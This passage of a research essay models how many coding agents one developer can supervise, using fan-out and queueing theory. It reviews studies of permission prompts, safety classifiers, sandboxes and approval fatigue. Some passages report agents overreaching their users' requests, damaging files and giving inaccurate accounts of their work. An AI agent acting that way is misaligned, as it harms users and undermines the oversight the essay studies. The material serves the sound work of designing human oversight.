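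The survey also can't show that overseeing AI caused the fatigue. A worker might use more agents because she has too much to do, and she would be tired either way. Respondents also estimated their own fatigue and productivity.

In the same survey, workers who used AI to replace routine tasks had 15 percent lower burnout scores but no less mental fatigue, according to Search Engine Journal's *Marketers report highest rates of AI brain fry, report finds*. The researchers distinguish burnout, which is emotional exhaustion, from the acute strain of overloaded attention and working memory. A developer could therefore enjoy delegating repetitive work and still be worn out by supervising the agents that do it.

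### Developers' accounts of their limits

In *Your parallel Agent limit*, Addy Osmani (2026) says he can supervise three to four agents at most. He finds that he gets more usable code from three tasks he reviews well than from six he half supervises. Much of the strain, he says, comes from worrying about what an agent he hasn't checked recently may be getting wrong. Similarly, people who leave a single agent running describe keeping part of their attention on it.

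His method suggests that review time accounts for much of the limit on how many agents he can supervise. For a two-hour session with three agents, he chooses tasks whose results he can review in half an hour each. Reviewing all three would take 90 minutes, three quarters of the length of the session, not counting time spent answering questions or correcting mistakes.

Osmani also says that two agents on new architectural problems tire him faster than four on well-defined migrations. The experience of Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about coding agents, suggests why. In posts on his weblog, Willison (2026) describes running six agents at once in November 2025, probably his most extreme case up to then. All six had the same instructions for upgrading similar projects. He had to remember only one plan, so moving between them was a much smaller context switch than moving between six unrelated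 tasks.

Three months later, Willison lost track of an entire feature. He knew he had worked on it the day before, but not which branch, copy or cloud machine contained it. He had written it in a temporary folder, which his computer erased when it crashed, and an agent recovered the code from its session logs. According to Osmani, Willison has also said that running four agents in parallel leaves him "wiped out" for the day by 11 a.m.

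Other developers seem to find this way of working easier. Peter Steinberger, whom Willison quotes, routinely runs three to eight agents, most of them in the same folder. He has tried isolating them, as is usually advised, but always returned to the shared folder because it was the fastest. How well this works probably depends on how familiar he is with the code and whether anyone else has to review it.

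Gergely Orosz, who writes about software engineering, has the impression that supervising parallel agents comes naturally to senior engineers because they are used to reviewing other people's work and making progress between interruptions. This is plausible, but it is his view of other engineers, not a measurement. Engineers who find the work exhausting may also have gone back to one agent without writing about it.

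## Calculating how many agents one person can supervise

Since the early 2000s, robotics researchers have been calculating how many robots one person can supervise. Half a century earlier, engineers studied a similar problem, how many factory machines one repairman could keep running. Their models use only a few durations as inputs, so they also apply to coding agents, as long as those durations include the time a person needs to switch between agents.

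### Fan-out

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich define fan-out as the number of robots a person can operate effectively at once. A robot that nobody attends to eventually drifts off course or stops at an obstacle. Its neglect time is how long it can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level, which for a coding agent is the run time. If *R* is the run time and *H* is the time a person spends on the agent whenever it needs her, one agent takes up the fraction *H*/(*R* + *H*) of her time. Fan-out is the inverse of that fraction:

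$$\text{FO} = \frac{R + H}{H} = \frac{R}{H} + 1$$

Suppose each agent runs for 15 minutes and then needs three minutes of handling. While one agent runs, the supervisor has time to handle five others, so her fan-out, the number of agents she can supervise at once, is 6. If she also needs two minutes to orient herself before handling each agent, each visit takes five minutes, and fan-out falls to 15/5 + 1 = 4. Orientation adds only a ninth to each agent's 18-minute cycle of running and handling, but it reduces the number of agents she can supervise by a third.

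Olsen and Goodrich account for context switching in the effort of an interaction, which they divide into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and expressing the instruction. They think that understanding the situation probably limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are, but they did not measure how long it takes. The formula overestimates how many agents one person can supervise only if someone enters the time spent typing an answer and leaves out the time spent reading beforehand.

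### Eighteen robots in a maze

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) tested the idea with simulated robots. Groups of eight people competed for prize money to find ten targets in a maze, and each person had 18 robots available. All the robots had the same controls but differed in ability. Simple robots stopped at any obstacle, bouncing robots could get around small obstacles, and planning robots found a path around whatever was within range of their sensors.

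Most of an interaction happens in the user's head, so the researchers couldn't time it directly. Instead, they measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving, and activity time as how long a robot kept moving after a command. They then divided activity time by fan-out to estimate the effort per interaction. If the theory was right, this effort should have been the same for all three types, because people used the same controls.

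| Robot | Fan-out | Activity time | Effort per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |

Fan-out more than tripled while effort stayed about the same. The differences in effort were not statistically significant, although a study of eight people could easily have missed a modest difference. Effort rose by 25 to 46 percent when the researchers reduced the screen resolution, which forced people to scroll, so the measure does change when the interface gets worse.

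A higher fan-out doesn't always mean that more work gets done. In another test, people kept an average of 4.44 bouncing robots moving at the slowest speed, but only 1.62 at five times that speed, because fast robots reach obstacles sooner. Multiplying the number of moving robots by their speed shows that the fast ones still covered about 80 percent more ground. A developer could likewise raise her fan-out by choosing a slower agent, but she would get less done.

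### Calls that nobody notices

The basic formula assumes that a person attends to each robot the moment it needs her. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Mitchell add two kinds of waiting. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her, which they call a loss of situation awareness. If *V* is the length of a visit, including orientation, and *W*<sub>Q</sub> and *W*<sub>A</sub> are the two waits, then

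$$\text{FO} = \frac{R}{V + W_Q + W_A} + 1$$

If each coding agent in the example also waits 2.5 minutes before the supervisor notices it, fan-out falls from 4 to 15/7.5 + 1 = 3.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits by having 12 people, most of them in military service or officer training, each supervise four simulated drones on bombing missions. The drones flew planned routes on their own, but operators had to change the plan when something unexpected happened. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected events and one with 13. The software had four versions, each used by three people. In most versions, operators also had to give the commands to arm and fire. The versions ranged from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

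Interactions averaged 81.5 seconds, waits in the queue 35.0 seconds, and waits due to lost awareness 263.7 seconds. In the busier sessions, lost awareness accounted for 72 percent of the drones' total waiting time, counting interactions as waiting. Including the waits in the calculation lowered the predicted capacity by 36 percent with the most automated version and by up to 67 percent with the others.

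Adding any wait to the denominator lowers the result, so only the size of the reduction is informative, and that rests on three people per version. Everyone supervised four drones, so the experiment did not test whether people could manage the predicted numbers. The formula also counts some time twice. While one drone waits in the queue, the operator is working on another, and the formula already includes that work as part of a visit. This matters little here because the queue waits were short. Time lost through inattention is not counted twice, because the researchers counted it only when the operator was doing nothing else.

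The software that did the most to point out future problems highlighted periods when several drones would need the operator at once and recommended schedule changes. Operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected drones that already needed them. A supervisor of coding agents could make the same mistake by rearranging a task list while an agent waits for an answer.

Cummings and Mitchell also describe reorientation time, which an operator needs to recover the right mental picture of a drone after working on something else. They could not separate it from the rest of the interaction, because a record of cursor movements shows when someone selects a drone but not when she understands its situation. Their 81.5 seconds therefore include an unknown amount of reorientation time, the part that matters most for coding agents.

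### Why irregular calls queue

Another problem with the extended formula is that waiting time depends on the number of agents, which the formula is meant to predict. Calculating the waiting time requires a model of how calls arrive.

Suppose a supervisor starts four agents at 10:00, and each run takes exactly 15 minutes and each visit exactly five. All four agents need attention at 10:15, and the last one waits until 10:30. After that, they need attention five minutes apart, each just as she becomes free, so none has to wait again. Holtman and Gunther (2008) point out in *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* that the queue breaks up the simultaneous requests. She now makes 12 visits an hour without a pause, as a fan-out of 4 implies.

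Real runs vary in length, so agents need the supervisor at irregular times. Sometimes two need her in the same minute, and one has to wait. At other times all four are running, and she has nothing to do for them. She can't use that idle time to shorten later waits.

The machine-repair model describes this situation. Machines run for random periods and then stop, and a single repairman fixes them one at a time. According to *Machine-repairmen problem*, a chapter of university lecture notes, the share of time when exactly *k* of *N* machines are running is

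$$p_k = \frac{a^k/k!}{\sum_{j=0}^{N} a^j/j!}, \qquad a = \frac{R}{V}$$

where *R* is the average run and *V* the average repair, or visit. The repairman is idle only when all *N* machines are running, so he is busy for the fraction 1 − *p<sub>N</sub>* of the time. With *R* and *V* in minutes, the number of visits per hour *X* and the average wait *W* before a visit are

$$X = \frac{60\,(1 - p_N)}{V}, \qquad W = \frac{60N}{X} - R - V$$

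The formula for *W* follows from one that Holtman and Gunther give for the total time a machine spends out of service. The term 60*N*/*X* is the average time from one visit to an agent to the next. Subtracting the run time and the visit time from it leaves the time the agent spends waiting.

For four agents with 15-minute runs and five-minute visits, *a* is 3. The terms in the sum are 1, 3, 4.5, 4.5 and 3.375, which add up to 16.375. All four agents are running for 3.375/16.375, or 21 percent, of the time, so the supervisor is busy for the other 79 percent and makes 9.5 visits an hour. Each agent's cycle takes 25.2 minutes, including 5.2 minutes waiting for the supervisor.

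| Agents | Length of visit | Supervisor busy | Visits per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 min | 60% | 12.0 | 1.9 min |
| 6 | 3 min | 81% | 16.2 | 4.3 min |
| 3 | 5 min | 65% | 7.8 | 2.9 min |
| 4 | 5 min | 79% | 9.5 | 5.2 min |
| 6 | 5 min | 95% | 11.4 | 11.7 min |
| 8 | 5 min | 99% | 11.9 | 20.3 min |

With four agents, spending two minutes on orientation at each visit reduces the number of visits by a fifth and makes the average wait more than two and a half times as long. At five minutes a visit, going from four agents to six adds about two visits an hour but more than doubles the wait. Going from six to eight adds only another half a visit an hour.

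Fan-out is therefore better understood as a limit on output than as a recommended number of agents. If each visit takes five minutes, a single agent needs three visits an hour, and a supervisor can make at most 12, four times as many, however many agents are running. The supervisor could reach that limit only by never pausing and by having a long queue of agents waiting.

People probably can't work that way for long. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70 percent of the time performed significantly worse. By that standard, someone who spends five minutes on each visit could supervise three agents but not four. The durations in this example are invented, so it is a coincidence that most of the developers Long and colleagues interviewed also usually ran three.

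*Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) describes a similar trade-off in an experiment where one person guided robots pushing objects through clutter. It compared 40 runs with one robot at a time to ten runs with four at once. Each run was limited to five minutes, so 20 tasks could take up to 100 minutes of the person's time one by one, but only up to 25 in groups of four. With four at once, however, robots waited an average of 15 seconds for instructions and succeeded slightly less often.

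### How well the assumptions fit coding agents

The lecture notes first assume that run and repair times follow an exponential distribution, in which short durations are common, a few are very long, and a run is equally likely to end in the next minute however long it has lasted. Agents' runs may not fit this pattern, but Sztrik (1985) proved that run times of any distribution with the same average give the same result, even if each machine has its own distribution, as long as repair times are exponential. A supervisor can therefore use her agents' average run time, but she needs a long record to estimate it because a few very long runs can dominate the average.

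The distribution of visit lengths does matter. In the next table, only the variation in visit length changes. There are still four agents, run lengths are exponentially distributed, and the average visit is five minutes. The figures come from a standard extension of the model to other distributions of repair time.

| Visits | Visits per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5 minutes | 10.1 | 3.8 min |
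| Exponential, average 5 minutes | 9.5 | 5.2 min |
| Four in five take 1 minute, the rest 21 minutes | 8.9 | 7.1 min |

The last row resembles a mix of permission requests and full reviews. While the supervisor spends 21 minutes on a review, the other agents are likely to stop one after another, some only for a permission she could give in a minute.

The model also assumes that agents run until they need someone. Olsen and Wood first measured how long each robot could run alone, but found that people intervened much earlier, partly because they expected a problem and partly because they didn't trust the robot. If a developer checks an agent after seven minutes because she is worried, its effective run time is seven minutes, even if it could have continued for 15.

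The model also assumes that agents stop independently, which can be false when they work on the same code. One faulty test may stop three agents at once, and a single answer may restart all three. The model would count three separate visits, so it would overestimate the work and underestimate how often calls coincide.

The most unrealistic assumption is that the supervisor has no other work. With four agents and five-minute visits, she is free for about 12 minutes an hour, in pieces that average less than four minutes. If she used this time to work on her own code, needed three minutes to find her place each time, and stopped as soon as an agent needed attention, many of the pieces would end before she had resumed her work. She would have only five or six productive minutes an hour, compared with about 37 if she supervised one agent. A developer who adds agents may therefore give up nearly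 all of her own programming well before she is fully busy according to the model.

### When another agent reduces output

In the machine-repair model, adding an agent never reduces the number of visits the supervisor makes per hour. Once she is always busy, she makes 60/*V* visits an hour, and more agents only lengthen the queue. This is true only if visits stay the same length. If orientation takes longer when there are more agents, *V* rises and she makes fewer visits an hour.

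A supervisor with more agents may confuse their instructions more often, because more of them are similar, and may forget more of each one, because more time passes before she returns to it. Software that tracks the agents may not solve this, since some developers felt less familiar with the code when they tested Long and colleagues' tracking tool.

Suppose orientation takes half a minute for each agent she supervises, so that four agents still mean two minutes, and handling still takes three:

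| Agents | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per hour, orientation always 2 min | 7.8 | 9.5 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| Visits per hour, orientation grows | 8.2 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 8.6 |

Output now peaks at five agents, and someone supervising eight gets less done than someone supervising four. This is an inference from the model, not a finding about developers. None of these experiments measured orientation time separately, and the half-minute is an invented figure.

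If orientation time depends on the wait instead, the effect could reinforce itself, because longer visits lengthen the queue and a longer queue makes the next visits longer. Visits can't keep getting longer indefinitely, though, because a supervisor who has forgotten everything about a task needs only as long as it takes to learn it from scratch.

The evidence from robots is mixed. When Olsen and Wood slowed the bouncing robots, people kept more of them moving, and the effort per interaction was 39 percent higher at the slowest speed than at the fastest. They attribute the increase to monitoring more robots and switching between them. But in a maze with fewer obstacles, people kept nine planning robots moving with less effort per interaction than any other type of robot required, perhaps because the planning robots rarely needed help with anything difficult.

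Holtman and Gunther show that computers can slow down in the same way. They imagine a repairman who has to compare every pair of broken machines before he starts, to decide on their order. If all the machines break down together, the output of *N* machines relative to one is

$$C(N) = \frac{N}{1 + \alpha(N-1) + \beta N(N-1)}$$

Here α is the share of a machine's cycle that repair takes up, or *V*/(*R* + *V*), and β reflects the extra work of comparing pairs. If β is zero, output levels off at 1/α, the same as fan-out, but any β above zero makes output peak and then decline. This has been compared with Brooks' law, which says that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Only measurements of real supervisors could show whether β is large enough to matter for three or four coding agents.

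### What longer runs change

If agents can work for 30 minutes instead of 15 and visits still take five minutes, a supervisor with four agents is busy only 53 percent of the time. An agent's average wait for a visit falls from 5.2 to 2.7 minutes, and the average number of agents running rises from 2.4 to 3.2. The improvement is smaller if longer runs also require longer visits.

Visits will probably get longer too, because an agent that works twice as long normally changes more code and makes more unchecked decisions. If visits double to ten minutes, the ratio of run time to visit time stays the same. The supervisor is again busy 79 percent of the time, with 2.4 agents running on average, and each agent waits twice as long. Her only gain from the longer runs is that interruptions are less frequent, though each one is larger.

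One long visit to an agent may take less time than two short ones, because some of the orientation, such as rereading the instructions, takes about as long for a large change as for a small one. But a large change can take more than twice as long to review as one half its size if its parts affect one another. An early mistake also leaves the supervisor with more work to undo after a longer run.

Longer runs may also require more preparation. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that can act alone for a long time if someone describes the world and the desired behavior in formal logic. Writing the description could take so long that the robot would take more attention overall than a less independent one. A developer who spends 20 minutes on a specification so that an agent can run for an hour should count those 20 minutes as part of the visit.

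### The value of a minute of supervision

The number of agents a supervisor has determines whether faster agents or shorter visits would help more. The table shows visits per hour with 15-minute runs and five-minute visits, and how that rate changes with each improvement alone.

| | One agent | Six agents |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 3.0 | 11.4 |
| Agents twice as fast | 4.8 (+60%) | 12.0 (+5%) |
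| One minute less orientation | 3.2 (+5%) | 13.5 (+19%) |

When a supervisor has one agent, making it faster increases output far more than saving her time on each visit, because she spends most of the hour waiting for it. With six agents, she is already busy 95 percent of the time, so an agent that finishes seven minutes earlier mostly spends longer in the queue. Saving one minute of her time on each visit then increases output almost four times as much as making every agent twice as fast.

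In this example, each five-minute visit lets an agent work for another 15 minutes. When agents are queuing, every minute the supervisor saves therefore adds three minutes of agent work. When none are waiting, a saved minute only adds to her free time, unless she has work of her own to do.

A factory manager has to balance the cost of idle machines against the cost of an idle repairman. Coding agents shift this balance, because an agent waiting for an answer uses almost no computing power, while a developer's time is expensive. It can therefore make sense to let agents wait, until the wait delays other work or makes the supervisor forget what an agent was doing.

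A team could also share its agents, so that whoever is free helps the next agent that needs attention. The lecture notes give an example with 60 machines and ten repairmen. If each repairman has his own six machines, the machines produce 35.3 parts a day. If the repairmen work in pairs and each pair shares 12 machines, they produce 37.4, because one repairman can help when the other has a queue. The example assumes that both repairmen can fix any machine equally fast, but a developer who takes over a colleague's agent has to learn the task first. The gain from sharing would disappear if the average repair took about 8 percent longer, which for a five-minute visit to an agent is less than half a minute of extra orientation.

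## What the findings imply for how agents ask for attention

Once several agents are waiting, output depends on how much of the supervisor's time each visit takes. Designers of coding agents can save some of that time by having agents ask less often, at better or more predictable moments, or with requests that are quicker to understand.

The table grades the main options by the most direct evidence for them. "Tested with agents" means researchers compared the design with an alternative while people supervised an AI agent (not always a coding agent) or answered its requests. "Carried over" means the evidence comes from older research on interruptions. "Inferred" means the option follows from a model, a survey or a plausible argument, and nobody has tested it on its own.

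| Recommendation | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Let software check routine commands and ask people only about the rest | Tested with agents | Nobody sees what the check misses |
| Keep standing permissions narrow and definite | Inferred from a test with agents | Time to write the rules |
| Agree on a plan before the agent starts | Inferred | Planning time |
| Let agents go ahead with steps that are easy to undo | Inferred | Some mistakes surface later |
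| Add a checkpoint early in a long task | Tested with agents | One more interruption |
| Let people postpone a question until a breakpoint | Carried over | Agents wait |
| Collect questions that can wait into batches | Carried over | Agents wait longer |
| Fix the times of check-ins | Carried over | Some stops are unnecessary |
| Send an alert whenever an agent stops, for whatever reason | Inferred | More alerts |
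| Show what a command will do, with evidence | Inferred | More to read |
| Show what has happened since the last visit | Tested with agents | Older mistakes are easier to miss |
| Help the supervisor find her place in her own work | Carried over | Software has to record her activity |

### Requests that people approve without reading

A permission request protects developers only if they read it. The 97 percent approval rate in Claude Code doesn't show whether they do, because if 97 percent of the requests are harmless, someone who reads every one carefully will approve the same share.

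Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work on code in a prepared environment. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. It gave the same commands to the classifier, the AI model that checks an agent's actions in auto mode. Two of the counts below are calculated from the others.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
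| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers refused the dangerous command in 13.6 percent of cases, and the classifier blocked it in 89 percent. If a tester had also reviewed every command, only six more of the 1,053 commands would have been stopped than with the classifier alone.

The test probably makes people look worse than they are. The testers had none of their own files at risk and knew they were in a study, though not what it measured. Anthropic also designed the test and makes the product being tested. But the gap is so large that developers could be several times as careful as the testers and still do worse than the classifier.

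Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Repetition may have worn down their attention. The drop could also have occurred because testers who clicked through quickly were more likely to reach the fiftieth request, and Anthropic's account doesn't rule this out.

Developers' own reports also suggest that many requests get little attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64 percent said they often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 61 percent among people who carefully review the agent's code and 67 percent among everyone else, a difference that was not significant. Someone who reviews code carefully therefore may not read permission requests closely.

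*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked 107 practitioners how they handle agents' requests for approval and let them choose more than one answer. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent that they skim them, and 21 percent that they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

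In the same survey, 77 percent said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests. A tool that asks only about such actions would limit its requests to those people already say they check more carefully. But people don't always check risky requests closely. The action that Wu and colleagues' respondents most often approved without close review was access to the internet and outside services, through which private data can leave the company.

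### Settling questions in advance

A standing permission is a rule that settles one kind of request in advance, such as always allowing the command that runs the tests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each person supervised a simulated day in which an AI agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and another had an automated reviewer. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

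People who set standing rules answered 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but setting the rules took time, and their total time was not reliably lower. The share of unwanted actions they stopped was 20 percentage points lower (confidence interval 8 to 32) than in the group that decided everything case by case.

The rules saved so little because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, so they still had to make most decisions later. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 themselves, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. They also approved more unwanted actions than people who had no rules, but the reason is less clear because the procedures differed in several ways.

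Developers seem more willing to decide in advance, sometimes too willing. According to Anthropic, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands by June 2026. Many of these rules allow any command that starts Python or Node, either of which can run any program. A useful rule has to be clear enough to settle the decision and narrow enough for the developer to foresee what it permits.

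Another option is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, so the developer can allow almost everything. Anthropic calls this approach safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

Rules about commands don't help with questions about the work itself, such as whether people should stay logged in after a change. A developer can settle some of these questions in a plan. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of its permission requests. They could hardly reject so many plans without reading at least part of them, although plans may also be wrong more often than commands, and rejecting a plan is a normal way to revise it.

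Planning saves a supervisor time if it prevents enough questions. Suppose she needs one minute to orient herself to an agent's question, half a minute to answer it, and two minutes to resume her own work. Each question then takes 3.5 minutes, so ten minutes of planning are worthwhile if they prevent at least three questions. Nobody has measured how many questions a plan prevents.

In *Your AI coding agents need a manager*, Osmani (2026) recommends a written brief that covers the intended outcome, the relevant code, the constraints, what the agent should leave alone, and how to verify the result. This is a practitioner's advice, not a research finding. A brief also can't cover everything, because people often discover an ambiguity only once the work is under way. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57 percent of respondents wanted agents to stop and check in when instructions were ambiguous.

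### When an agent should go ahead

If an agent reaches a choice that the plan doesn't cover, it can ask or make the choice itself and record it. Let *c* be the time a question costs the supervisor, *p* the probability that the agent would choose wrongly on its own, *q* the probability that asking her prevents the mistake, and *L* the time she would later need to repair it. Asking saves her time only if

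$$p\,q\,L > c$$

If asking takes 3.5 minutes of the supervisor's time, the chance of a mistake is one in ten, and an answer always prevents it, then asking saves time only if the mistake would take more than 35 minutes to repair. An agent that has to name a new function should therefore choose a name and continue. It should ask before building an hour of work on a guess about how long users stay logged in.

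For permission requests, *q* may be far below 1. If the supervisor would catch only 13.6 percent of the mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did, asking in this example would be worthwhile only if the repair took more than four hours. When the damage is permanent, *L* has no upper limit, so the agent should ask. But a low *q* means her approval is weak protection, so the software needs another safeguard.

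Whether a step is reversible depends on the circumstances as well as the command. Deleting a file does little harm if the project's history contains a copy, but may be permanent if the file was never saved there. Reading a password changes nothing on the computer, but once the agent sends it elsewhere, nobody can take it back. Salerno and colleagues argue that permission systems should make reversibility clearer, partly because practitioners already rely on backups and version control to recover from mistakes.

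When agents ask for attention less often, people find some mistakes later. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with 48 people who supervised simulated agents. The agents filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of eight to 16 steps. In one condition, people checked the work only at the end. In the other, the agent also stopped for checks at intermediate points calculated to minimize the expected total time. When people found a mistake, they marked the first wrong step, and the agent redid the work from there.

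| Where the mistake occurred | Change in total time with intermediate checks |
|---|---|
| Early | about 29% less |
| Middle | about 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

On average, intermediate checks reduced the time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81 percent of participants preferred them. However, six of every seven tasks contained a mistake, and a more reliable agent would often stop when there was nothing to correct.

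The participants also had no work of their own to resume. If each had needed two minutes to get back into another task, a single additional check would have taken more time than the 36 seconds saved. Coding tasks can run much longer than these, so a mistake at the start can waste far more time. For someone with other work to do, the results support one check near the beginning rather than several spread through the task. Checking takes the least time when the agent presents its plan, because there is no work to redo yet.

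### Twelve questions an hour

Suppose agents still have 12 questions an hour that only the supervisor can answer, and each takes a minute of orientation and half a minute to answer. That is 18 minutes an hour however she arranges them. She also needs two minutes to resume her own work after each interruption. With *B* interruptions an hour, the total in minutes is

$$T = 12\,(1 + 0.5) + 2B = 18 + 2B$$

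If the questions arrive evenly and she answers them in batches, the average wait before she starts on a batch is half the time between batches, or 30/*B* minutes.

| Delivery | Minutes spent on questions and resuming | Minutes left for her own work | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 42 | 18 | None |
| Six batches an hour | 30 | 30 | 5 min |
| Three batches | 24 | 36 | 10 min |
| Two batches | 22 | 38 | 15 min |
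| One batch | 20 | 40 | 30 min |

Answering agents' requests in three batches an hour gives the supervisor twice as much time for her own work as answering each one immediately. Going from three batches to one saves her only another four minutes and triples the agents' wait.

The two-minute resumption lag is an assumption, and it may be too short for batches. She is away for six minutes to answer four questions, and the theory of fading goals implies that she forgets more in that time than in the minute and a half it takes to answer one. But she would need eight minutes to resume after each batch before the total rose back to 42 minutes. The saving is therefore fairly robust, although nobody has measured the lag after single questions or after batches with coding agents.

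Batching questions makes agents wait for answers. If agents ask twelve questions an hour and each question waits ten minutes, the agents are idle for a total of 120 minutes every hour, which means an average of two are idle at any time. Agents whose questions come last in a batch also wait while the supervisor answers the others. This may not matter if she has ten agents, or if each agent can work on something else in the meantime. If she has only two or three, batching can stop most of the work.

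Removing questions can help more than rearranging them. If software or a plan settled eight of the 12 questions, the supervisor could answer the other four as each one arrived. This would take 14 minutes an hour, compared with 24 for answering all 12 in three batches, and no agent would have to wait for the next batch.

Batching is also wrong for problems that get worse with time, such as a failing deployment or a process running up a large bill. An agent should report these immediately. A request to approve a risky action can wait, because an agent that stops before deleting a database does no harm in the meantime. But if the request arrives among a dozen routine ones, the supervisor may approve it out of habit. A tool should present it separately, even if it delivers all the requests at the same time.

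For most other questions, McFarlane's experiment supports using a brief notice that the supervisor can open when she is ready, although people who could postpone tasks left more of them undone. A tool could limit this by repeating the notice after a fixed time. The notice should also be discreet, because even a glance of a few seconds can make someone lose her place.

Software that holds an agent's question until a breakpoint in the developer's work would spare her from glancing at it mid-task. It needs a maximum delay, because a developer who is deep in a problem may go an hour without reaching a breakpoint the software can detect. Bui and Evangelopoulos propose, but do not test, using signals such as idle time, editing pace, the calendar, and which messages the developer has recently dismissed to estimate how disruptive an interruption would be.

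### Knowing when the next question will come

A batch every 20 minutes also makes interruptions predictable, which may itself help. In *Control and Anticipation of Social Interruptions*, Carton and Aiello (2009) interrupted people twice during a computer task. People who could anticipate the interruptions performed significantly better than those who could not, and people who could prevent them reported significantly less stress, even if they never did so. A switch that silences agents might therefore reduce stress even for a supervisor who never uses it. However, the interruptions in the study came from people, and turning a person away is harder than muting a program.

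A field experiment by Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues with 237 smartphone users gives some support for batching. *Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity* reports that participants who received their notifications in batches three times a day felt more attentive and productive and less stressed. These are self-reports, and the batches made notifications both rarer and more regular, so the result doesn't show which of the two changes helped. An agent's question also often holds up work until someone answers it, which few phone notifications do.

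Expecting an interruption may itself take effort. In *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance* (2026), researchers varied how often they interrupted people doing a task with several steps. When interruptions were more frequent, people resumed faster and made fewer mistakes about which step came next, but they worked more slowly on tasks that weren't interrupted. Perhaps they were slower because they put more effort into remembering their place in case they were interrupted. If so, a supervisor who knows that no agent will interrupt for the next 20 minutes could work faster. The experiment varied the frequency of interruptions, not their predictability, so it supports this only indirectly.

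So far, agents' estimates of when they will finish have been too inaccurate to make the agents predictable. A tool could show a range based on similar past tasks, but a supervisor can't plan around a range of five seconds to an hour.

Fixed check-ins avoid the need for a forecast. Osmani suggests telling agents to stop and report what is blocking them if they have made no significant progress in 15 minutes. This roughly limits how long an agent can be stuck without the supervisor knowing. But the rule depends on the agent's judgment of its own progress, so an agent that is confidently solving the wrong problem won't stop. Check-ins at set times would catch that case, but they would also stop agents that are doing well, unless those agents can report and keep working.

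Without reliable alerts, the supervisor has to check on the agents herself. If she checks every five minutes, she interrupts her own work 12 times an hour, and an agent that stops will still wait an average of two and a half minutes for her. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, people who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were also more likely to say that agents had reduced their satisfaction with the work (a correlation of 0.34).

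Alerts save a supervisor from checking whether an agent is still running only if she can trust that no alert means it is. They therefore have to cover crashes, lost connections and exhausted usage limits as well as finished work. A crashed agent can't send a message, so a separate program has to watch it. Long and colleagues' dashboard worked this way, but their experiment didn't measure how often people still checked for themselves.

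### What to show a returning supervisor

How long a supervisor takes to get oriented depends largely on what she sees when she opens an agent's question. The table shows what a tool could display in the opening example, where an agent replacing a login library interrupts work on a billing bug. The details are invented.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| The decision | Should people who are already logged in stay logged in? |
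| What each answer leads to | Yes: the old and new libraries must run side by side for 30 days. No: everyone has to log in again once. |
| Evidence | The two files affected and the test that fails |
| Choices since her last visit | Kept the old password rules and left the mobile app unchanged |
| Her own place | The invoice test she last ran and the function she last edited |

Current permission requests often lack the first three parts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, found that most requests in deployed products are a single line containing a raw command. Products show more, such as a comparison of the old and new text, mainly for file edits.

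A request to run a command can reveal very little about what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a Python setup script, which looks routine but permits whatever code the script contains. The researchers examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and the way people reviewed the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports fall into both groups. The reports show that this weakness exists, but because they cover only problems, they can't show how often such requests lead to damage.

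Wu and colleagues found that people who inspected a comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action, including destructive commands, without close review. The researchers suggest that the comparison gives people something concrete to check. Careful people may also be more likely both to inspect the comparison and to review sensitive actions closely.

Evidence also protects the supervisor against inaccurate summaries. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 63 percent of respondents had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed. An agent can more easily get its own account of the work wrong than a test result or a list of changed files that another program generates.

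The recommendation to show only what is new has some direct support. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, each check took 38 percent less time on average when people also checked at intermediate points, because they had to consider only the latest steps. They spent more time checking in total because there were more checks. A list of the agent's choices may also help, since some people who tested the side chat discovered unwanted decisions that way. The risk is that once someone approves an early mistake, it never appears on the list again.

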